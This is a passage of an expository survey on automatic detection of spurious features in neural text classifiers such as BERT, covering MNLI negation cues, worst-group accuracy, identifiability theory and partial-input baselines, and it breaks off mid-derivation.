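# Automatic Detection of Spurious Features in Neural Text Classifiers: Methods and Reliability

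## What a spurious feature is and what a detector must establish

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or non-toxic for an online comment. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and they can score well on such examples by relying on the wrong features. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), the words "animated" and "spielberg" pushed a simple sentiment classifier towards "positive", as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece".

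A spurious feature is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for the label in the task as intended. A genuine feature is a reason for the label. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model uses. Automatic detection methods try to find shortcuts that nobody has listed beforehand. They report candidate features, each of which must be tested to see whether it is a shortcut.

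### Why training rewards any cue that works

The standard classifier in this research is BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained the network on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words. For each task, they then added an output layer that produces a score for every label, and fine-tuned all the parameters on labelled examples. BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use it, partly because earlier work has established some of the cues it picks up and they can check a new detector against those cues.

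Fine-tuning lowers the average loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. The loss depends only on the prediction and the label, so any cue that raises the predicted probability of the correct label lowers it, regardless of why the cue and the label are connected.

MNLI, the dataset used in the running example below, contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Each pair is labeled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). One bad rule is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that go against it, so a model that follows it labels about eight of these pairs correctly for every one it gets wrong.

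Giving up a shortcut can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built misleading cues into three text datasets, in three different ways. They divided the training data into environments, which are parts that may differ in how strongly a spurious feature predicts the label, and compared standard training with a method that penalises relations that vary between environments. Standard training scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points higher than this method on data like the training data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower when they reversed the cue.

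### The word "never" and its odds ratio

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, created MNLI by showing paid workers a premise and asking for three new sentences: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. A quick way to write an incorrect sentence is to negate the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found traces of such habits throughout the data, with "never" among the words that most strongly indicate contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the new sentence (the hypothesis), and so could not compare it with the premise, reached 53.9% accuracy on one MNLI test set, where always giving the most common label yields 35.4%. These habits skew the dataset as a whole without making any single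 example wrong.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a pipeline in which language models propose features and test them, put the association between "never" and "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. Their detailed results attach that figure to a list of 21 negation words, of which "never" is one. Their other figures for the list make it possible to rebuild the counts, here scaled to 3,000 pairs with 1,000 for each label:

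| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contains a word from the list | 316 | 278 |
| Contains none | 684 | 1,722 |

Among hypotheses with a negation word, the odds of contradiction are 316 to 278, or 1.14. Among the rest, they are 684 to 1,722, or 0.40. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.86, where 1 would mean no association. The probability of contradiction is 28% without a negation word and 53% with one, so it is a little less than double, not 2.86 times as high.

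The figure also depends on which words the feature includes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used only four: "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the matching counts for 206,175 training pairs, which yield an odds ratio of about 7.4. The longer list includes everyday words such as "not" and "don't", which presumably weaken the association.

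### Correlation, use and illegitimacy

To call "never" a shortcut, a detector must establish that the word correlates with the label, that the model uses it, and that this use is illegitimate. Even a large odds ratio is evidence only of the correlation.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, a detector must examine the model itself. One method is a counterfactual edit, a small rewrite that removes or adds one feature and is meant to leave the correct label unchanged. Another is attribution, which scores how much each word of an input, or each training example, contributed to a prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava applied edits to ten features that correlate with labels in MNLI, and tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training. Both models used the negation list. BERT also used three other features tied to contradiction, with odds ratios between 3.35 and 8.05,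 that had no reliable effect on RoBERTa. Because both models learned from the same dataset, no statistic of that dataset could have revealed this difference.

The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It failed the test on both models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the test may have had too few examples. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and the reported average drop in the predicted probability was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for the negation list.

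Illegitimacy is harder to establish because it depends on the task's purpose. In IMDB film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 5.26 between strong praise such as "superb" and the positive label. That is well above 2.86, but a sentiment classifier should use such words.

A negation word such as "never" can be necessary to a label without being sufficient for it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these two properties, which the word "spurious" tends to blur. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label. The name "Spielberg" in a review scores low on both. Negation scores high on necessity, because removing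 "not" from "The differential will not grow" may mean the sentence no longer contradicts its premise, so even an ideal reader has to take the word into account. It scores low on sufficiency, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. In their experiments, removing negation from a model's internal representation hurt its performance significantly.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe negation as logically independent of the inference relation, which is hard to reconcile with this. It is more careful to say that "never" alone is a spurious feature, while "never" together with a premise that it denies is a genuine one. The premise "He has not once been to Paris" entails the hypothesis "He has never been to Paris", but a model that predicts the label from the word "never" alone will call the pair a contradiction.

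Someone therefore has to specify the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts from a set of features relevant to the intended task and formally defines any other feature's correlation with the label as spurious. The training data alone provably cannot supply that set.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a reported feature that is not a shortcut, and it can occur when any of the three claims is false.

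The correlation may be due to chance. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 172 candidate features for MNLI against each of three labels, for a total of 516 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of these would pass even if no feature were really connected to a label. They correct for this and repeat the tests on separate data.

The correlation may be real but unused, as with the three features that RoBERTa ignored.

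The model may also be right to use a feature that a detector flags. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the same pipeline returned a list of ten "spurious" features that includes derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Editing these terms out moved BERT's prediction by 66.8 points, more than editing out anything else on the list. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so even very strong evidence that the model uses a feature does not rule out this kind of false alarm.

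A miss is a shortcut that the model uses and the method does not report. Misses are hard to count on natural data because nobody has the full list of shortcuts. Experimenters therefore use planted shortcuts, which are spurious features they insert into the training data so that they know what a detector should find. Joshi and colleagues, for example, added "!!" to the end of a quarter of MNLI hypotheses, with 90% of those labeled "neutral". A detector that fails to report "!!" on a model that relies on it has clearly missed a shortcut.

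### What "without human labels" means

Nearly all of these methods need task labels, such as "contradiction" or "toxic", which are normally available because training the classifier required them. The methods do not use feature labels, which record whether each text contains the spurious feature. The training method of Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, requires both kinds of label for every training example. If the feature is the word "never", a computer can produce the feature labels in seconds, but someone must first think of that word, and detection is supposed to automate that step. For a feature such as "mentions a religious group", labeling the texts also takes work.

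Automatic methods still depend on human judgement in several ways. Some compare the training data with a reference corpus, so the choice of corpus limits which features they can find. Ravuru and Srivastava object that a bias is rarely absent from the reference corpus when both datasets come from the same annotation procedure. For example, MNLI and its predecessor SNLI share a procedure, and negation is associated with the contradiction label in both. Other methods can find only concepts that people listed in advance. When a language model proposes the features, human judgement enters through the prompt. *UNMASK* prompts the model for patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task", so the result also depends on how the model interprets the task.

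The least visible way for feature labels to enter a method is through the validation set, the held-out data researchers use to choose its settings. If they choose the settings that work best on examples labeled for the spurious feature, the method has used feature labels, even if it was trained without them.

### The datasets and worst-group accuracy

Seven datasets recur in the experiments. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. MNLI has about 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, around three rules of thumb based on shared words and sentence structure. In half of the pairs, the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does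 not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored far below chance on such pairs.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced CivilComments, a set of online comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identities. The usual version, from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), has 450,000 comments and eight identities. The concern is that a classifier will treat the mere mention of an identity as toxic.

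For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies, with 28 occupations as labels and gender as the suspect feature. When they deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his", differences in accuracy between men and women shrank but did not disappear. Other words evidently stood in for the deleted ones, so a detector that reports only "she" would have found only part of the shortcut. Two other datasets, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews), contain film criticism labelled positive or negative.

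Average accuracy hides most of the harm that shortcuts do. Researchers therefore divide the test data into groups, where a group is the set of examples that share a label and the presence or absence of a given feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The numbers below are invented, for a classifier that leans on negation words:

| Group | Examples | Correct | Accuracy |
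|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contradiction, negation word | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 340 | 272 | 80% |
| Other label, negation word | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Other label, no negation word | 460 | 437 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 883 | 88.3% |

Worst-group accuracy here is 55%. If the classifier got every example in that group wrong, its average accuracy would fall only to 86.1%. Using real data, Sagawa and colleagues split MNLI into six groups (three labels, each with and without negation) and found that a conventionally trained BERT had 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, so the weakness appeared only on new text.

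The measure is limited as evidence of shortcuts. It requires feature labels for the test data and covers only the features used to form the groups. It is also noisy for small groups. With 40 examples, an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of about 8 points. Sagawa and colleagues enlarged the validation and test portions of MNLI for this reason. Some of the gap may also arise because one group is harder than another. For example, entailments that contain a negation often require more careful reading than those without one.

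### A name and a location

A name such as "negation words in the hypothesis" may be enough for auditing a dataset. Steering a model requires more information, because it means changing the model's activations or output scores at run time to alter its behaviour without retraining it. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and computes 768 numbers per word piece at each. To change activations, one must know which layer to change and along which direction, and the name "negation" specifies neither. A direction is a vector in activation space along which the network is thought to represent the feature.

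Once a feature has a name, one can look for its location by collecting texts with and without it and finding the direction that separates their activations. But that direction may carry the legitimate use of "never" along with the shortcut, and suppressing it would then damage both. A method can also find a location without a name. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, can identify a direction that strongly affects the label. People can interpret many of these directions, but not all, and they cannot judge whether the model should use a direction without knowing what it represents.

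## What theory says can be learned without labels for the spurious feature

Whether a model should use a feature depends on the task, and theorists usually replace that judgement with a measurable property, stability. A feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Much of the theory treats stable features as genuine and unstable ones as spurious. This is not always right, because a shortcut is also stable if every source of data contains it.

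Even with this substitute, texts and labels alone are not enough. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that once the environments are pooled, the data do not show which features are stable.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a text has two features, A and B, which take the values 0 and 1 like the label. Each matches the label in 80% of examples. The data come from two sources of equal size, and within each source, whether A matches the label is independent of whether B does. In world 1, A matches the label in 80% of examples from both sources, while B matches it in 90% of examples from one source and 70% from the other. In world 2, A and B are swapped.

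| Data | Both agree | Only A agrees | Only B agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World 1, source 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| World 1, source 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| World 1, pooled | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| World 2, source 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| World 2, source 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| World 2, pooled | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The pooled rows are identical, so any detector that receives only pooled data must give the same answer in both worlds. If it reports B, it is correct in world 1, but in world 2 it wrongly flags B and misses A. More data will not help, because the frequencies converge to the same four numbers in both worlds. Recording each example's source would distinguish the worlds, because only the unstable feature's agreement with the label changes between sources, from 90% to 70%.

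Examining the trained classifier does not help either if it has learned only from the pooled data. Training would produce the same range of classifiers in both worlds, with the same errors and activations. A pre-trained model such as BERT is different because it also carries information from other text.

### The theorem and its proof

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. Here, X<sub>v</sub> denotes the stable features, X<sub>s</sub> the spurious ones and Y the label. For essentially any pooled distribution P(X, Y), the features can also be divided into "stable" features X′<sub>v</sub> and "spurious" features X′<sub>s</sub>, where X′<sub>v</sub> includes at least one feature from X<sub>s</sub>. With suitable random noise, this new division generates exactly the same P(X, Y).

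The proof rests on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in more than one order:

P(X<sub>v</sub>) · P(Y | X<sub>v</sub>) · P(X<sub>s</sub> | Y, X<sub>v</sub>) = P(X<sub>s</sub>) · P(Y | X<sub>s</sub>) · P(X<sub>v</sub> | Y, X<sub>s</sub>)

The left side describes generating data by drawing the stable features first, then a label that depends on them, then the spurious features. The right side gives the same distribution with the stable and spurious features exchanged. To turn it into a causal process, Lin and colleagues draw a uniform random number and convert it into a label with the right probability given X<sub>s</sub>, then generate X<sub>v</sub> in the same way. In the example above, this means drawing B, copying it as the label 80% of the time and flipping it otherwise, then drawing A with the right probability given B and the label. If there are several stable features,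 the proof swaps only one of them.

The alternative process can be absurd. For film reviews, the name "Spielberg" might determine the rating, and the reviewer might then pick the word "masterpiece" to match. Any reader would reject this, but only by using knowledge of English and of reviewing that the word counts do not contain. The theorem therefore limits detectors that treat features as bare symbols, but does not rule out success by a detector that uses the meanings of the words.

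The problem also arises when the inputs are graphs rather than lists of features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves that no algorithm can find the stable part of a graph without two assumptions about how the data vary.

### A method that works until the roles change

Lin and colleagues also tested the argument on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the usual version of this dataset, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while its colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They built a second version in which colour agrees 85% of the time in both training environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the training environments are pooled, the two versions have the same distribution. In the test data, the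 unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard, on the stable feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

IRM penalises relations that vary between the environments it is given. EIIL infers environments from the behaviour of a first, biased model, and LfF trains a second model with more weight on examples that the first gets wrong. Only IRM did well on both versions of the dataset. EIIL assumes that the stronger cue is spurious. It did about as well as IRM on the usual version, where that assumption is correct, and failed on the other, where it is wrong. Someone who had tested only the usual version would have concluded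 that EIIL does not need to be given environments. Any test of a detector in which the planted shortcut is always the strongest cue can mislead in the same way.

### Information that breaks the tie

Identifying the stable features requires information beyond the texts and labels. Lin and colleagues add an auxiliary variable Z, such as the date or place of each example, and learn a rule ρ that sorts examples into environments by their value of Z. They prove that this identifies the stable features if two conditions and some technical assumptions hold.

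- Once the stable features are known, the sorting gives no further information about the label: H(Y | X<sub>v</sub>, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X<sub>v</sub>), where H is the remaining uncertainty.
- For every spurious feature, some way of sorting by Z makes its relation to the label differ between environments.

Both conditions are also necessary for the method. Suppose Z is the publication date of each review. If reviewers grew more generous over the years, so that the same words came with higher ratings, the date would carry information about the rating beyond what the words provide, and the method would discard genuine features. If a spurious word predicted the rating equally well in every year, the method would keep it. Sorting examples by their labels violates the first condition, and so does giving each example its own independent weight, as EIIL does.

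Lin and colleagues' method improved with more auxiliary information when the task was to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities and gender was the spurious feature. Its worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with one additional attribute, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments built from the gender labels themselves. None of these experiments used text.

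Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, look for a usable Z in the input, among features that are independent of the label but related to how the spurious features behave. In reviews, these might be phrases that reveal which website a review comes from, if both sites have the same share of positive reviews. The argument assumes faithfulness, meaning that two quantities are never independent just because opposite influences cancel. Under that assumption, a feature independent of the label cannot be an effect of it, so it adds nothing about the label once the label's direct causes are known. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it adds two assumptions, faithfulness and the existence of such features, and the example with A and B has no third feature to use.

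### When the environments are known

Knowing the environments breaks the tie in the example, but it may not be enough in general. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, under two conditions, the feature sets that pass a stability test are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. The environments must reveal instability in every set that contains an effect of the label, and in every set that omits a direct cause. A collection of sources can satisfy either condition without the other. Even when both hold, a stable set can include irrelevant features, and only the smallest stable set consists of the direct causes alone. Testing for stability on finite samples is also difficult. Two natural test designs wrongly rejected stable sets 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. In a detector, such rejections would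 produce false alarms.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask how different the environments have to be. They describe each example by d numbers with a Gaussian distribution. The stable information lies in k independent directions, and the other d − k directions are spurious. Their separation parameter γ (gamma) measures how far the spurious part moves between environments. With the stable part of an example held fixed, they compute the gap between each spurious coordinate's highest and lowest expected values across environments. γ is the largest such gap, averaged over examples as a root mean square. If environments only shift averages, and the coordinate that moves most has a mean that ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 across environments, γ is 0.5.

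Pooled data amount to a single environment, for which γ is zero. Several environments are no better if they do not differ in the relevant way. In the model that Zhou and colleagues study most closely, environments differ only in how strongly the label shifts the spurious coordinates. If those shifts are the same everywhere, no quantity of data identifies the stable directions. Otherwise, under further conditions, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

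k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and k(d − k) is how many numbers it takes to specify the stable directions. Well above this threshold, the error shrinks as data accumulate. Well below it, every method has a substantial error on at least some distributions. Halving γ quadruples the requirement. Adding environments reduces the number of examples needed in each, but the total stays at k(d − k)/γ², so many similar sources are worth no more than a few with the same γ.

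The formula holds only up to a constant that depends on the data, so it does not give an actual count. It also requires the environments to differ along every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. For a BERT activation with d = 768 dimensions and k = 1 stable direction, that means at least 768 environments, while MNLI has ten genres. Fewer can be enough when the spurious variation is confined to a few directions, but the theorem does not cover that case.

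In simulations with invented features, diversity mattered more than the amount of data. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In the default setting, four of the 20 features were stable, so random picking would also score 20%. In a separate comparison, a tenfold increase in examples raised the share from 70% to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues' other main result is that some datasets have a single stable direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find from the same number. The result assumes that a certain problem of recovering a hidden sparse pattern is computationally hard. Related problems, such as finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a random network, make this assumption plausible, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from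 them. The result is also worst-case, showing only that such datasets exist, and ordinary text corpora may be much easier. For example, efficient recovery is possible when the stable directions involve few features, or when the spurious features' correlations with the label change visibly between environments. Anyone with labelled environments can check for such changes by computing each feature's correlation with the label in each environment.

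An earlier hardness result, also for the worst case, assumes only the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Gu, Fang and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial set of features predicts the label identically in two environments, even for linear models whose covariances are known exactly.

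### What makes a text feature spurious

Defining genuine features as causes of the label is awkward for text. The workers who wrote MNLI's hypotheses were given the labels first, so the words are effects of the label. The smallest stable set in Patel's sense would then contain no words from the hypothesis, and a classifier limited to that set would have no basis for a prediction. One can also say that the label comes from whoever reads the finished text, which makes the words causes of the label. Researchers who study text have therefore proposed definitions based on what happens when someone changes a feature.

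In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) begin with a property Z that an analyst thinks should not affect the prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, a sentiment classifier that is invariant to cuisine should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score.

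Nobody observes the same naturally written text with different values of the spurious feature Z, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that an invariant classifier's predictions must satisfy in ordinary data. The condition depends on the direction of causation between text and label. If the label shapes the text, predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z across all examples.

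The choice between the two tests matters for negation in MNLI. In the counts rebuilt earlier from Ravuru and Srivastava's figures, 53% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 28% of the others. A perfect classifier reproduces this difference, so it fails the overall test but passes the within-label test. Veitch and colleagues turned both tests into training penalties for BERT. The within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on MNLI, but the overall penalty did not improve it.

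An analyst can use this account to check a candidate feature Z but not to find one, because the analyst has to name and measure Z first. Passing the test also does not prove that the classifier is invariant to Z. For example, a perfect classifier passes the within-label test for negation, even though its prediction should often change when "not" is deleted.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) separates two ideas that discussions of spurious correlation tend to merge. A feature is informative if it predicts the label by itself. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature doesn't change the correct label. Eisenstein uses a small grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was delicious" to argue against the "competency problems" view that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

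Suppose that 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of sentences about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" helps predict the label, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change a sentence's sentiment. Now suppose positive sentences are half "was great" and half "wasn't bad", while negative ones are half "was bad" and half "wasn't great". Neither "great" nor "wasn't" predicts the label on its own, because each is equally common under both labels, but swapping "great" for "bad" or "wasn't" for "was" reverses the sentiment.

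A feature can therefore be informative without affecting the correct label. The reverse is possible, but it requires such an exact balance that it will hardly ever occur in real text. Nearly every word that affects the correct label will correlate with some label, but so will many words that don't affect it, so correlation alone is weak evidence of which kind a word is. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the task. He also points out that neither informativeness nor effect on the label distinguishes "wasn't" from "great". Researchers who call negation spurious and praise genuine therefore need some further reason.

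### Why negation should not simply be deleted

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes "not" highly spurious. Under this definition, spurious features are either irrelevant to the label, like "Spielberg", or necessary for it, like "not". Word overlap in MNLI is also necessary. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and removes the entailment.

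Eisenstein's grammar shows how deleting a necessary feature reduces accuracy. Suppose 10% of sentences under each label contain a negation, and the classifier can't see whether a sentence has "was" or "wasn't". The best it can do is predict the label from the adjective, which is right for 90% of sentences and wrong for every negated one. Deleting the feature removes any correlation between negation and the label, but it also removes the information needed to interpret "wasn't great".

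Joshi and colleagues observed the same effect in RoBERTa. They repeatedly projected its internal representations so that a simple classifier could no longer detect a given feature. Erasing word overlap sharply lowered accuracy on examples where overlap is misleading, even though it should have helped there. Erasing the "!!" they had planted made no significant difference.

Balancing the training data so that a feature no longer predicts the label is gentler, but it works differently for the two kinds of feature. When "!!" was balanced, models trained only on examples containing it did about as well on examples without it. When word overlap was balanced, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, perhaps because the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. So for a necessary feature, the classifier should stop predicting the label from the feature alone, but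 it must keep the feature itself and the ways it combines with other words. Telling which kind a feature is requires judging how the correct label changes under edits, which Joshi and colleagues say is expensive and needs people.

### The assumptions behind practical methods

Practical methods avoid the impossibility theorem by assuming something about spurious features that the pooled data cannot confirm. One common assumption is that a network learns them early. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a simplified model: β<sup>s</sup>(2α − 1) > β<sup>c</sup>. Here β<sup>s</sup> and β<sup>c</sup> are the strengths of the spurious and genuine features in the input, and α can be read as the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 80% agreement, the condition holds only if the spurious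 feature is more than 1.67 times as strong as the genuine one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports experiments in which the periods when the network learned the two kinds of feature could not always be separated.

Other methods compare corpora. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions, so comparing the two kinds of text could reveal that the association is spurious. Language models can supply the task knowledge that Eisenstein calls for, to the extent that they understand the task.

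| Assumption | How it breaks the tie | One way it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features are spurious | Suspect whatever a weak model can learn | "Superb" is a simple cue in a film review, and a genuine one |
| Spurious features are learned first | Suspect whatever the model uses early in training | The genuine feature is as strong, so the model learns both together |
| Spurious features vary across corpora | Suspect whatever predicts the label in one corpus only | Both corpora come from the same procedure, as SNLI and MNLI do |
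| A language model knows the task | Ask it which features are no reason for the label | It misreads the task, as when *UNMASK* listed "idiot" as spurious for toxicity |

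## Statistical tests on the training data

The oldest automatic detectors search the training data for simple features that predict the label, on the assumption that no such feature should. They do not use the model being checked. Researchers can test this assumption on sentence pairs with a partial-input baseline, a classifier that is given only one of the two sentences. For example, whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

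### Classifiers that see half of the input

On SNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues, which counts only words and pairs of adjacent words, reached 67.0% accuracy, where always giving the most common label yields 34.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, gave a small neural network the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six and exactly matched it on the other four. Six of the ten are shown here:

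| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Automatic word replacement | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

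A high score does not show which cue the classifier found, or whether the cue is illegitimate. The task in SPR is to decide whether someone or something in a sentence has a certain property, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient". The network can often answer from the meaning of "experts", which is knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the dataset. In FN+ the cue seems to have been bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that the network had labelled correctly, 50 as entailed and 50 as not entailed. Of the entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

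A dataset can contain spurious features even if a partial-input baseline scores low on it, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) lists pairs in which the hypothesis "A boy is crying", or something close to it, occurs under both "entailment" and "contradiction", so the hypothesis alone does not determine the label. But whenever the premise mentions a camera, the label is "contradiction", presumably because people smile for photographs. A model given both sentences can learn this rule, but a baseline given only the hypothesis cannot.

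The method is still in use, partly because language models now write training data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write hypotheses from the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. BERT then predicted the label from the hypothesis alone with 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the human-written hypotheses. The models' hypotheses were much more repetitive than the human-written ones. GPT-4's training hypotheses contain the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, nearly always in hypotheses labeled as contradictions. A BERT model trained on the human-written hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human-written ones (72%), which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain the same patterns in a stronger form.

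### Scoring single words

To find out which words give the label away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word w and label y:

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) · p(y)) ] = log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

The score is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if the label is more common among examples with the word than among all examples. In SNLI, general words such as "outdoors" and "animal" scored high for entailment, and words that add detail, such as "tall" and "sad", scored high for neutral. "Sleeping" scored high for contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo caption. No single word choice accounts for much of the data, since none of the top five words for any label occurred in more than about 8% of that label's hypotheses.

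PMI favours rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has p(y | w) = 1, so with three equally common labels it gets the maximum score of log 3, or 1.10 (natural log). "Nobody" occurs 592 times in the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used, 93% of the time in contradictions, but scores only 1.03. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI, which lowers the score of "nobody" to about 0.78 and that of the word that occurs once to 0.01. Poliak and colleagues instead ignored words with fewer than five occurrences and ranked the rest by frequency.

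Multiplying PMI by the number of occurrences favors frequent phrases too strongly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) shows that this score ranks "a man" first among SNLI's two-word cues for entailment, although only 37% of its occurrences are in entailments. Multiplying by the logarithm of the count instead ranks "a human" first, and 93% of its 1,236 occurrences are in entailments. All these scores can rank words, but none has a natural cut-off between cues and noise.

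### The competency assumption and the z-test

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a significance test instead of choosing a cut-off. They start by claiming that meaning lies in how words combine, so no single word should carry information about the label. For every word w, p(y | w) should be 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. They call a task with this property a competency problem and regard every departure from the property in a dataset as spurious.

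Real datasets do depart from it, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason as biased sampling. Imagine someone who collects film reviews from a source in which the assumption holds. Whenever a review contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector throws it away with probability r and draws another. All the positive reviews with "amazing" survive, but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones. As the two were equally common to begin with, the share of positive reviews among the survivors is

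p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

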